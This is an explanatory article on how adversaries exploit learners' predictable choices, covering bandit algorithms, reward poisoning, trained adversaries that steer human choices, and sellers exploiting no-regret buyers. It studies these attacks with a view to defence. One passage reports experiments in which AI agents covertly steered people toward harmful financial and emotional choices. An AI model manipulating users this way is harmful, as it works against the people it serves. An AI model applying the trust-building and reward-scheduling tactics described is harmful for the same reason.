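# How a learner's predictable choices can be exploited to lower its reward, and how counterfactual reasoning can defend it

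## What does it mean to exploit a learner's tendencies?

To exploit a learner is to use its predictability to lower its reward. A learner is a person or program that repeatedly chooses among options and adjusts to the rewards it receives. Most learners have habits, such as favouring one option or returning to whichever one was last rewarded. Anyone who controls the rewards and has worked out these habits can attach the rewards to options the learner is unlikely to choose. The learner then receives less than it could have, although nobody has lied to it or interfered with its choices. Game theorists and researchers on learning algorithms have studied this problem for decades. A more recently proposed defence comes from causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) presents it as a decision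 rule for agents that have biases and operate in adversarial environments. The learner treats its own impulse as evidence and considers what reward it would receive by acting differently.

A coin-guessing game shows the mechanism on a small scale. In each round a player calls heads or tails while an opponent, who has not heard the call, lays down a coin with one side up. If call and coin match, the player pays the opponent a dollar. If they differ, the opponent pays the player a dollar. Suppose the player calls heads 70% of the time, at random. An opponent who knows this should lay heads every round, and the player's average loss is then

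0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1 = $0.40 per round,

or about $40 over a hundred rounds. The rules themselves favour nobody, since a player who calls heads and tails with equal chances breaks even on average whatever the opponent lays. The whole loss comes from the habit. A milder habit costs less (55% heads loses ten cents a round), and a clumsy opponent gains less from it. One who merely copied the player's 70:30 mix would match on 58% of rounds and win 16 cents.

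An opponent can exploit the order of a player's choices as well as their frequency. A player who alternates between heads and tails calls each half the time, but an opponent who has spotted the pattern wins every round.

### The bandit problem and regret

Researchers study this kind of repeated choice as the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. In the problem, a gambler faces a row of machines and must choose which lever to pull with each coin. Each option is called an "arm". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who was interested in clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient. Website operators now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show.

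In each round the learner picks one arm and sees the reward from that arm, usually a number between 0 and 1. It does not see what the other arms would have paid. In the simplest version, the stochastic bandit, every arm pays out according to its own fixed probabilities, which the learner does not know. The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between trying arms it knows little about and playing the arm that has done best so far. (Bandit researchers call the second activity "exploitation", a usage that has nothing to do with an adversary exploiting a learner.)

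Regret is the reward a learner missed compared with some stated better policy. The usual comparison is with the best single arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes the regret after T rounds as

R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms the learner chose. If two arms win 60% and 40% of the time and a learner splits a hundred rounds evenly between them, it expects 50 wins where the better arm would have given 60, so its regret is 10. When an adversary sets the rewards there may be no fixed averages to use. The comparison then runs over the rewards as they actually fell: what the best single arm would have collected, minus what the learner collected.

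Regret depends on the policy the player is compared with. A player who always called tails would win a dollar every round against the opponent who always lays heads. The 70% player's regret is $1.40 per round compared with that policy and $0.40 compared with calling at random.

### Four standard algorithms

Epsilon-greedy usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. With two arms and ε set at 0.1, it plays the highest-average arm in 95% of rounds, because half of the random picks also land on that arm.

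Thompson sampling, from the 1933 paper, starts by treating every possible win rate of each arm as equally likely and updates these probabilities after each reward. In each round, it draws one win rate for each arm from the current probabilities and plays the arm with the highest draw. The draws for a rarely tried arm vary widely, so that arm can still have the highest draw.

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm, so arms played less often get a larger bonus. Except for ties, the rule involves no chance, so anyone who knows it and has the record of past choices and rewards can compute the next choice.

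EXP3 makes no assumption about where the rewards come from. It keeps a running estimate of each arm's total loss and picks the next arm at random, with each arm's probability falling exponentially as its estimated loss grows. It receives only the loss of the arm it played, so it divides that loss by the probability it had of playing that arm, which makes the estimates correct on average.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with K arms and n rounds, EXP3's average total reward is at most √(2nK ln K) below that of the best single arm. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 167, less than 2% of the maximum total reward. This is a strong guarantee when an adversary may set the rewards, but it only compares EXP3 with playing one arm throughout. A policy that picks different arms in different rounds could get much more reward than EXP3, and the theorem doesn't bound that difference.

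### Three kinds of adversary

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi introduce hostile rewards with a rigged casino, whose owner can set the gain of every machine at every moment. The owner would not set all gains to zero, because the gamblers would leave. Such an adversary has to pay out something, but it can choose where. Its payout rule is a table that gives the probability of a win for each option in each situation. How much it can harm a learner depends on what it knows when it commits to that table.

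| Adversary | What it sees | When it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The learner's past behaviour, up to the moment it sets the payout rule | Once; the rule then stays as it is |
| Adaptive | Everything the learner has done so far, including its response to earlier rewards | Repeatedly, as play goes on |
| Predictor | Enough to forecast the learner's final, deliberate choice | Before the learner makes that choice |

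In the coin game, the opponent who learns of the 70% habit and then always lays heads is a fixed adversary. A player who notices this can switch to tails and win a dollar every round. An adaptive opponent would eventually notice the switch and start laying tails. A predictor does not need to wait, because it forecasts each call. If its forecasts are correct with probability q, it wins 2q − 1 dollars per round on average, which is 80 cents at 90% accuracy.

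The words "final" and "deliberate" matter because a player may feel like calling heads, think better of it, and call tails. Heads is the natural choice, the one the player would have made if nothing had interrupted it, and tails is the action taken. Such second thoughts defeat an opponent who has prepared only for the impulse, but they don't help against a predictor that foresees them too.

Textbooks make a similar distinction between "oblivious" adversaries, which set rewards without regard to the learner's actions during play, and "non-oblivious" or adaptive ones, which respond to those actions. The fixed adversary in the table is a narrower case of the oblivious kind, since oblivious rewards may still vary from round to round on a schedule. Rewards can also adapt without anyone intending harm. In one of Slivkins's examples, a shop's pricing algorithm offers a discount on a new product,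 and customers try it, grow to like it, and become willing to pay full price.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a short proof that an adversary can exploit any learner that chooses without randomness. Such a learner's next choice follows from its history, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can compute it. Whenever the learner is about to play arm 1, the adversary assigns a loss of 0 to arm 2 and 1 to every other arm. Whenever the learner is about to play any other arm, the adversary assigns a loss of 0 to arm 1 and 1 to the rest. The learner therefore incurs a loss of 1 in each of the n rounds. In every round, exactly one of arms 1 and 2 has a loss of 0, so one of them has a loss of 0 in at least half the rounds, and playing it throughout would have given a total loss of at most n/2. Any deterministic learner can therefore be made to suffer regret of at least n/2 against the best single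 arm. The adversary can even simulate the learner in advance and write down all the losses before the first round.

The proof fails if the learner randomizes, because the adversary must then set the rewards without knowing which choice the learner will draw. EXP3's guarantee relies on this randomization. Even a predictor can do no better than chance against a fair coin whose result it cannot foresee. But randomizing can also forgo reward. In the coin game, calling at random earns zero on average, even against an opponent whom a more observant player could beat every round.

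With an adaptive adversary, regret becomes ambiguous. It is usually calculated against what the best single arm would have earned on the rewards that occurred, but if the learner had always played that arm, the adversary would have set different rewards. On the recorded rewards, always calling tails might appear to earn a dollar a round, but an adaptive opponent would have stopped that almost at once. Slivkins compares the learner with the "best-observed arm", the one that did best on the rewards that actually occurred, and acknowledges that guarantees of this kind are not always satisfactory.

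### Falsified rewards and altered inputs

Two better-known attacks on learning systems resemble this one but work differently. The closer is reward poisoning, in which the adversary alters the rewards reported to the learner. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the adversary sees the learner's situation, its action and the true reward, then reports an altered reward to the learner. The paper measures an attack by the total size of its alterations. It proves that, in the class of multi-step decision problems it studies, some environments are naturally resistant. In these environments, the total alteration needed to force the learner into the adversary's chosen behaviour grows in proportion to the length of training, even when the learner uses an ordinary, unprotected algorithm.

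Attackers can tamper at other points too. The attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) inserts fake records of actions and rewards into a bandit learner's log before deployment and can change nothing afterwards. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović study a trained model that keeps learning from the rewards it sees during use, some of which an attacker has corrupted. They still score the model on the true rewards.

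That way of scoring shows how exploiting a learner's tendencies differs from poisoning. Poisoning creates a gap between the reward a learner earns and the reward it sees. Suppose two arms win 60% and 40% of the time, and an attacker reports enough of the first arm's wins as losses to make it look worse than the second. The learner moves to the second arm and gives up 0.2 wins per round on average because its records are wrong. The player in the coin game has accurate records and loses money because of where the opponent puts the winning side, so a defence that looks for corrupted records would find none.

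Some cases are borderline. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes an adversary that intercepts each reward and adds an amount it chooses before passing it on. This is falsified feedback if the adversary changes only the number the learner sees. If the learner actually receives the altered amount, the adversary has changed the real rewards, as in the rigged casino.

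An exploited learner sees its situation correctly, its chosen action is carried out, and it receives the reward that the payout rule assigns. Adversarial examples, by contrast, alter what a learner perceives. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines them as modified inputs that stay close to the original but change a trained model's prediction, and cites stop signs that vision systems took for speed-limit signs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes a counterpart for bandit learners, "context poisoning", in which the adversary changes the situation the learner observes but not the reward attached to it. The paper distinguishes this from "action poisoning", in which the adversary replaces the learner's selected action with another.

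### Steering a choice and lowering a reward

An adversary may want a learner to choose a particular option, or it may want the learner to earn less. The two aims often go together, but Zhu points out that the option an attacker favours need not be the worst one, and that the attacker may have no interest in maximizing the learner's regret. For example, a seller who wants customers to pick a certain brand does not care whether they end up worse off. An adversary can also lower a learner's reward without changing its choices. In the coin game, the opponent never influences what the player does, and the player loses reward by continuing to call heads 70% of the time.

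The distinction matters for interpreting experiments, because some measure only steering. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* reports simulations in which a standard reward-learning model made 100 choices between two options. Each option held 25 rewards, and the designer could choose only the trials on which they appeared. A schedule fixed in advance and optimized against that model drew 64% of choices to the target option, where chance would give 50%. A schedule optimized for a different model drew only 53%. These results show that a fixed adversary with a good model of the learner can shift its choices, and that the size of the shift depends on the model being right, but they do not establish that the simulated learner earned less.

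*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports results from people who played under the same constraint and earned one cent per reward. Its adaptive algorithm placed rewards on the target side at regular, slowly lengthening intervals for as long as the participant stayed there, and stopped the pattern when the participant chose the other side. The algorithm also had to place 25 rewards on the other side, and it put many of them on trials where the participant seemed committed to the target. Participants chose the target side 69.8% of the time, a stronger bias than any competing algorithm achieved, fixed or adaptive.

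The effect on earnings was smaller and is harder to interpret. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly, between 40% and 60% on the target side, collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. Someone who chose the target side on every trial would have collected all 25 of its rewards, and someone who flipped a coin would also have expected 25. A completely steered participant therefore does no worse than one who chooses at random, but does worse than one who notices when rewards are turning up on the other side and goes after them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also did not assign people to be more or less biased, so part of the gap may reflect that attentive players both explore more and earn more. The experiment is good evidence that an adaptive schedule can steer people, but weaker evidence of how much steering reduced their rewards.

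## How does an adversary learn what people will choose?

The opponent in the coin game already knew that the player calls heads 70% of the time. A real adversary has to infer such habits from a person's past choices. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories built machines that did this, using electrical relays for memory. The machines played the opponent in the coin game against people at the laboratory, so they won whenever the picks matched.

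### Two guessing machines

Hagelbarger's 1956 paper on the machine, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggests in its abstract that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment could help the telephone industry, whose customers' needs change. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) described the rules of both machines and rebuilt them in software.

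Hagelbarger's machine classified each round by three facts: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or switched its pick, and whether it had won the last round. For each of the eight possible situations, it kept a counter that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when switching would have won. The counter could not go above +3 or below −3, so old rounds effectively stopped affecting it. The machine also recorded the results of its last two rounds in each situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with probability 3/4, and if it had lost both, it picked at random.

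Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations but described them from the player's side, according to the list from Shannon's memo reprinted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). Suppose the player loses, switches, and loses again. The machine looks up what the player did the last two times this happened. If the player switched both times, the machine predicts another switch. If the player switched only once, the machine picks at random. Storing two responses for each of the eight situations takes 16 bits of memory.

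An umpire device connected the two machines, and over several thousand games Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. In software versions, Shannon's rules won by almost the same margin, averaging 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. Hagelbarger's rules were still ahead after 50 rounds in three of the ten games, which Breazu and colleagues attribute to the machines having too little history to predict well.

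Against people, Shannon's machine "beat all comers", according to a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone, but that phrase doesn't give the margin. Breazu and colleagues also wrote their own predictor, which finds the longest run of recent moves that has occurred before and predicts that the same move will follow. It beat Shannon's rules by 57.3 to 42.7 over 100 rounds. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues didn't report those scores because they varied so much from person to person.

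All of these machines depend on the opponent having habits. Satat's *Mind Reader* combined 26 simple predictors, giving more weight to whichever had been guessing best. Against a player that chose at random, the program guessed wrong about half the time, and the race to 500 points lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds.

Shannon's memo, in the passage quoted by LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, compares the machine's play to the method in Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", in which a player wins by reading the opponent. It contrasts this with the approach of the game theorist John von Neumann, which is to randomize and break even. Shannon's machine could do better than that against most people, but worse against someone who knew its rule, because its bets also follow a pattern. Such a player could respond the same way twice in a given situation, then do the opposite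 when the machine bet on a third repeat. By repeating each new response once and then switching, the player would win every second visit to that situation for certain and half of the others, or 75% of rounds. To do this, the player would have to keep track of eight situations at once, which is difficult.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

Shannon and Hagelbarger chose the eight situations by hand, and their machines only guessed the next pick. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a neural network to find the patterns, then trained a second program to exploit them. The second program controlled what people experienced in the task, so it could accept a worse result on one trial to influence choices many trials later.

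The first step was to fit a recurrent neural network to records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions. A network of this kind keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that it updates after every trial and that summarizes what has happened so far. Its inputs are the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. Its output is a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

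L = −Σ log π(aₜ),

where π(aₜ) is the probability the network had given to the action the person actually took on trial t, and the sum runs over all trials and all people. An action that the network had rated at 80% adds 0.22 to the total, and one it had rated at 20% adds 1.61. The networks were tiny by the standards of machine learning. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the two-armed task, eight for the response task and three for the trust game.

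Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the network and used it as a simulated person to train the adversary. The adversary was a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, and it was rewarded whenever it got the simulated person to behave in the intended way. It trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run with human volunteers. In two of the three tasks, it also received the network's internal state, which summarized how the simulated person had been responding.

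The last step was to test the adversary on new people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The fitted network now took in each person's real choices and rewards instead of making choices itself. It updated its internal state and passed that state to the adversary, which decided what the person would encounter next.

| Task | People used to fit the network | New people tested | What the adversary controlled | Result |
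|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed choice, 100 trials | 484 | 157 | Which arms would pay on each trial, with exactly 25 rewards per arm | 70% of choices went to the target arm; an even split would be 50% |
| Response inhibition, 350 trials | 770 | 139 | The order of the signals, with the number of each kind fixed | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 in random order |
| Trust game, 10 rounds | 232 | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with a fairness-seeking one | The share of the money repaid: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | The profit-seeker earned more than a random trustee; the fairness-seeker narrowed the gap in earnings |

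**Two-armed choice.** The adversary had to place 25 rewards on the arm it was steering people away from. In simulations against the fitted network, it began by rewarding the target arm several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled there, it put rewards on the other arm, where they would go unnoticed, and rewarded the target arm less often, saving those rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target arm more often. One simulated player tended to try the other arm, find nothing, and go straight back. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other arm just after each of these visits, when the player was least likely to choose it.

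The adversary steered people's choices, which probably cost them little money. Participants earned a cent per reward, but Dezfouli and colleagues' measure is the share of choices that went to the target arm. To raise that share, the adversary hid the other arm's rewards and placed the target arm's rewards where people would find them. An adversary trying to lower earnings would have hidden both arms' rewards.

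In the **response inhibition** task, people press the space bar when they see a common "go" signal and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" signal, which appears in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the trials. It received no information about the person's responses, so it was a fixed adversary, as defined in the earlier table. Its order still led people to make 23% more errors than a random order did.

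People in the original data became more likely to press wrongly as the task went on, and the adversary moved no-go signals toward the end. It did not put them all there, presumably because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly. The adversary caused about two extra errors in 350 trials, among people already screened for making fewer than 32. These errors did not reduce their pay, since the task had a flat fee.

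**The trust game.** Here the person is an investor who receives 20 units in each round and can hand any part of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor hands over x units and the trustee repays a share f of the tripled sum, the investor finishes the round with

20 − x + 3fx

units. Investing therefore pays only if the trustee returns more than a third. In the original data, where repayments were random, people tended to invest more after a generous repayment.

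The profit-seeking adversary exploited that tendency. It repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% to investors who had risked very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fairness-seeking adversary also repaid well early on to raise investment, but then aimed for equal totals. For example, when an investor risked 10 units, it sent back about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each side with roughly 20.

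This task comes closest of the three to exploitation as defined here. The profit-seeker kept whatever it did not repay, so for any given investment its gain was the investor's loss. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. This alone doesn't show that investors ended up worse off than if they had kept all their money, because tripling the investment gave the two sides more money to divide.

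Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated people taking advice from an AI system under attack and found the same pattern of building trust and then exploiting it. More frequent attacks did not always do more harm, and a few attacks timed to the user's level of trust could have a stronger effect. Experiments with real people are scarce. Fan and colleagues screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, mainly by automated filtering, and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

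### What changes in the person

Dezfouli and colleagues could describe the adversary's tactics, but they could not use their network to explain in simple terms how those tactics affected people's habits. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted even smaller networks, with four units, to people's choices in a two-armed task and a go/no-go task. With so few units, they could plot how the network's preference moves after each kind of event. If the same event kept happening, such as choosing the first arm and getting nothing, the preference would settle at a level called a fixed point. Comparing fixed points with and without an adversary shows which responses have changed.

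In the two-armed task, the fixed point for choosing the first arm without reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds. This corresponds to a rise from about 44% to 75% in the probability of choosing one of the arms.

The conference site has two abstracts for the paper by George and colleagues, and they differ on how much of the response pattern the adversary changes. In one, the adversary alters only specific parts of the pattern. In the two-armed task, the responses to missing rewards shifted significantly, but the responses to rewards did not (p = 0.396). In the other abstract, the adversary reshapes the entire pattern. The narrower description fits the two-armed results better, because both abstracts give the same figures for the missing-reward shift and the second also reports no change in the response to rewards. However, a non-significant result can still miss a small change. In the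 go/no-go task, both abstracts report changes in the responses to both kinds of signal.

The narrower reading also fits the tactics above. An adversary that saves up its rewards needs people to stay with the target arm through unrewarded trials, so how they react to getting no reward matters most. However, a fixed point is a property of the fitted network under endless repetition, which no participant experienced.

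George and colleagues propose using the method for auditing. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour and treat unusual drift in the missing-reward fixed point as a sign that someone is engineering the rewards. It is unclear whether this would work outside the laboratory, since people's responses also change for ordinary reasons.

### Steering without a trained network

An adversary may not need a large collection of choice records. The two-armed task came from a competition in "choice engineering", which means using mathematical models of choice to design rewards that steer people. Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein set it out in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, and their work also supplied the choices of the 484 people used to train the network. Under the same limit on rewards, the pattern-based algorithm by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues steered people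 almost exactly as strongly as Dezfouli's trained adversary. The participants were different, so we can't rank the two methods from these results, but an algorithm based on a good guess about human habits seems to have done about as well as a neural network.

Language models can also steer people's choices through conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some agents were designed to help, and others to covertly push people toward a harmful option. Some of the manipulative agents were also given a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people shifted toward harmful options about 60% of the time with a manipulative agent and 36% with a helpful one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42%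 and 13%. The psychological tactics made almost no difference.

These agents worked through conversation and had no control over rewards. The experiment also measured preferences, so it provides evidence of steering but little evidence about lost earnings. However, it suggests that an adversary can use what a language model has already learned about people in general, without first collecting thousands of choices in the specific task.

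### How much data, and how well it carries over

Shannon's machine started with no data and needed only two matching responses in a situation before it began to predict, though in the software contests 50 rounds were barely enough to produce a lead. Dezfouli's adversary had its model before a new person began the task. The three networks were trained on roughly 48,000 choices in the two-armed task, 270,000 responses in the go/no-go task and only 2,300 investments in the trust game. Each network learned from its whole group's data, which was enough, but the minimum could be much lower. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already fitted networks of this type to data from 101 people, 67 of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression.

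The kind of data may matter more than the amount. All three networks learned from people playing when nobody was trying to manipulate them, so an adversary can prepare from existing records. It also needs no earlier data on the particular person it will face. In the two-armed task and the trust game, it learned the person's habits during play, and in the go/no-go task it did not use them.

The models also worked on new people, though less well. In the two-armed task, the adversary drew 76.4% of choices to the target when it played the fitted network and 70% when it played people. Measured from an even split, the effect on people was about three quarters of the simulated one. The trust-game adversaries also did slightly worse against people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those whose choices were used to fit the models. They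 add that a more general problem is that an adversary pushes play into situations that are rare in ordinary records, where the network predicts poorly. They kept their networks small to limit this problem. Another remedy would be to retrain the network on data gathered under the adversary and repeat the process.

An adversary trained against one kind of learner works much less well against another. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. That adversary drew 73.4% of the algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1% of the choices made by the network fitted to people. The adversary trained on people drew 55.2% of Q-learning's choices to the target. Most of the advantage came from modeling how a particular kind of learner responds to rewards.

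People also differ in how they respond to an adversary, and group averages hide these differences. George and colleagues classed 36% of their subjects as resistant, and these subjects had been close to indifferent between the options before the adversary began. A person's baseline fixed point predicted how far the adversary would shift it, with a correlation of −0.60. That accounts for about a third of the variation between people, which is enough to help an adversary pick promising targets but too little to predict reliably how any one person will respond.

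## How can a learning algorithm be exploited through its own update rule?

An adversary has to infer people's habits from records. It has much less to infer about a standard learning algorithm, because anyone can look up the rule that turns past rewards into the next choice. The algorithm may choose at random, but its probabilities depend on past rewards, so an adversary that controls the rewards can change those probabilities.

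Even a "no-regret" algorithm such as EXP3 can be exploited this way. No-regret means that the algorithm's regret against the best single option grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. An opponent can profit because this guarantee does not compare the algorithm with policies that switch between options.

### Learners that follow running totals

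Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, gave the weakness a precise form. For each option i, let σᵢ(t) be the total reward the learner would have collected by playing i in every round up to t. A learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever

σᵢ(t) < σⱼ(t) − γT

for some other option j, it plays i in round t with probability at most γ. T is the number of rounds, and the learner counts as mean-based if γ shrinks toward zero as T grows. In a run of 10,000 rounds with γ = 0.05, an option that has fallen more than 500 behind another gets at most 5% of the play.

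Multiplicative weights is a relative of EXP3 for learners that see the reward every option would have given. It plays each option with probability proportional to e^(εσ), where σ is the option's total reward so far and ε = √(ln K / T) for K options and T rounds. With two options and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0083. The learner still plays an option about 30% of the time when its total reward is 100 behind the other's, but only 1.5% of the time when it is 500 behind.

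Braverman and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights and a common version of EXP3 are mean-based. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds a random bonus to each option's total reward and plays the option with the highest result, is also mean-based. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, also list epsilon-greedy as mean-based, provided that ε shrinks over time. If ε is a small constant, the algorithm keeps playing worse options a fixed share of the time, so it doesn't meet the definition, but this would barely hinder an adversary.

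Follow-the-leader, which always plays the action with the highest total reward so far, is also mean-based. It is not a no-regret algorithm, because it uses no randomness, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi showed that an adversary can force large regret on any deterministic learner.

A learner that sees only its own rewards has to spend some rounds on poor options to learn that they are poor. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) proves that for such learners γ cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√t. After 10,000 rounds this limit is on the order of 1%, small enough that an adversary can still predict the learner's choices very well.

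These proofs do not cover UCB or Thompson sampling, for which the evidence comes mostly from attacks that alter rewards. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019) finds that both, along with epsilon-greedy, still perform well when the arms can manipulate their rewards only to a limited extent. An unrestricted attacker can cause UCB and epsilon-greedy to incur regret proportional to T, measured against the best arm, with alterations whose total grows only with log T.

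### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues apply the definition to a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In their example the buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round. It is 25 cents half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time, which averages 50 cents. Over 1,200 rounds, a seller who posts one fixed price can expect at most $300. (Prices of 25 cents, 50 cents and $1 all give that figure.)

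The buyer runs a mean-based algorithm, with separate running totals for each value it might place on the item. The seller accepts bids of zero or one. A bid of zero wins nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of one always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs $1 for the last 600.

| Buyer's value | Total for bidding one after round 600 | Change per round after that | When the buyer stops bidding one |
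|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | +$150 | −75 cents | Round 800 |
| 50 cents | +$300 | −50 cents | Round 1,200 |
| $1 | +$600 | 0 | Never |

(The totals assume that the buyer had the same value in every round.)

The buyer pays $1 in every round from 601 to 800, which earns the seller $200. After that, it pays only when its value is 50 cents or more. This happens in half of the remaining 400 rounds, so the seller collects another $200. The total is $400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

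The free rounds give the winning bid a lead in total reward, and the buyer then keeps overpaying until that lead is gone. The regret guarantee holds throughout. A buyer that values the item at 50 cents pays $1 for it all through the second half and finishes with a total of zero, the same as if it had never bid.

How much the buyer loses depends on which price the schedule is compared with. Under the schedule, the buyer receives items worth $550 to it over 1,200 rounds and ends up $150 ahead after paying. A fixed price of 25 cents would have left it $300 ahead, but a fixed price of 50 cents would have left it $150 ahead, the same as the schedule. Much of the later research likewise measures the opponent's gain, so the learner's loss has to be calculated separately.

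The seller can earn even more when it offers more bids. Braverman and colleagues stagger the free and expensive periods of the different bids so that some bid is always in the lead, whatever the buyer's value, and the buyer ends with almost nothing. Over a long enough run, the seller's revenue can come arbitrarily close to the buyer's entire value, which is $600 in this example. The seller can write the whole schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works for every distribution of values. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers. Their seller knows that the buyers are mean-based but not which algorithm each one runs.

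Braverman and colleagues argue that even a sensible buyer could go on paying $1 for something worth 50 cents, because the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the price schedule. A buyer partway through the schedule cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly.

A buyer could adopt a rule of never bidding more than its value. This prevents full extraction, but the seller still keeps some of the gain. Suppose the seller accepts 50-cent bids throughout, charges buyers what they bid, and rejects 25-cent bids for the first 400 rounds. When the buyer's value is $1, the 50-cent bid builds up such a large lead that the 25-cent bid catches up only at the very end. The seller collects $350.

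It is unclear how often real buyers are vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's Bing search engine in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. But some no-regret learners are not mean-based and can't be exploited in this way, so the study doesn't show that most of these advertisers were vulnerable.

Braverman and colleagues built one such learner, which compares its results with those of every single bid and with how it would have bid if its value had been lower. When its value was 50 cents, the buyer in the table would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 25 cents and stop at round 800, when its total was still $200. If a learner has no regret on either comparison, the seller can beat the best fixed price only by an amount that becomes negligible per round.

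### A game in two phases

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from auctions to games in general. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the optimizer, knows this and plans ahead. The benchmark is the optimizer's commitment value, or Stackelberg value, which is the highest average reward it could get by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, and letting the learner respond as well as possible.

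The optimizer can get at least nearly its commitment value against any no-regret learner by playing a fixed mix of actions, which the learner can easily learn to respond to. Deng and colleagues gave an example in which the optimizer gets much more. In each cell below, the optimizer's payoff comes first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
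|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, which gives it a reward of 2. It cannot get this by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If it announces Bottom with probability above one half, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If the probability is one half or less, no reply gives the optimizer more than 0 on average, so its commitment value is 0.

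Now let them play 1,000 rounds, with a learner that always picks the option with the highest running total.

In **rounds 1 to 500**, the optimizer plays Top. Left gains 0.1 a round and leads throughout, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. By round 500, the totals are +50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right.

In rounds 501 to 550, the optimizer plays Bottom instead. Left now loses 1 a round but starts with a lead of 50, so the learner keeps playing Left until that lead is gone.

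From round 551 to round 1,000, the learner plays Right because it has the highest total payoff, 0, and the optimizer collects 2 a round. Middle is the learner's best reply to Bottom, but its total is still negative from the first phase and reaches Right's only in the last round.

The optimizer ends with 900, or 0.9 a round. A real mean-based learner shifts its probabilities more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer's average payoff per round still approaches 1 in long games as the small payoff shrinks. As in the auction, the optimizer can fix its sequence of actions in advance.

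The learner earned zero. It would also have earned zero by playing Middle or Right throughout, so its regret against the best single option is zero. But it would have earned 550 if it had switched from Left to Middle when the optimizer switched.

### Swap regret

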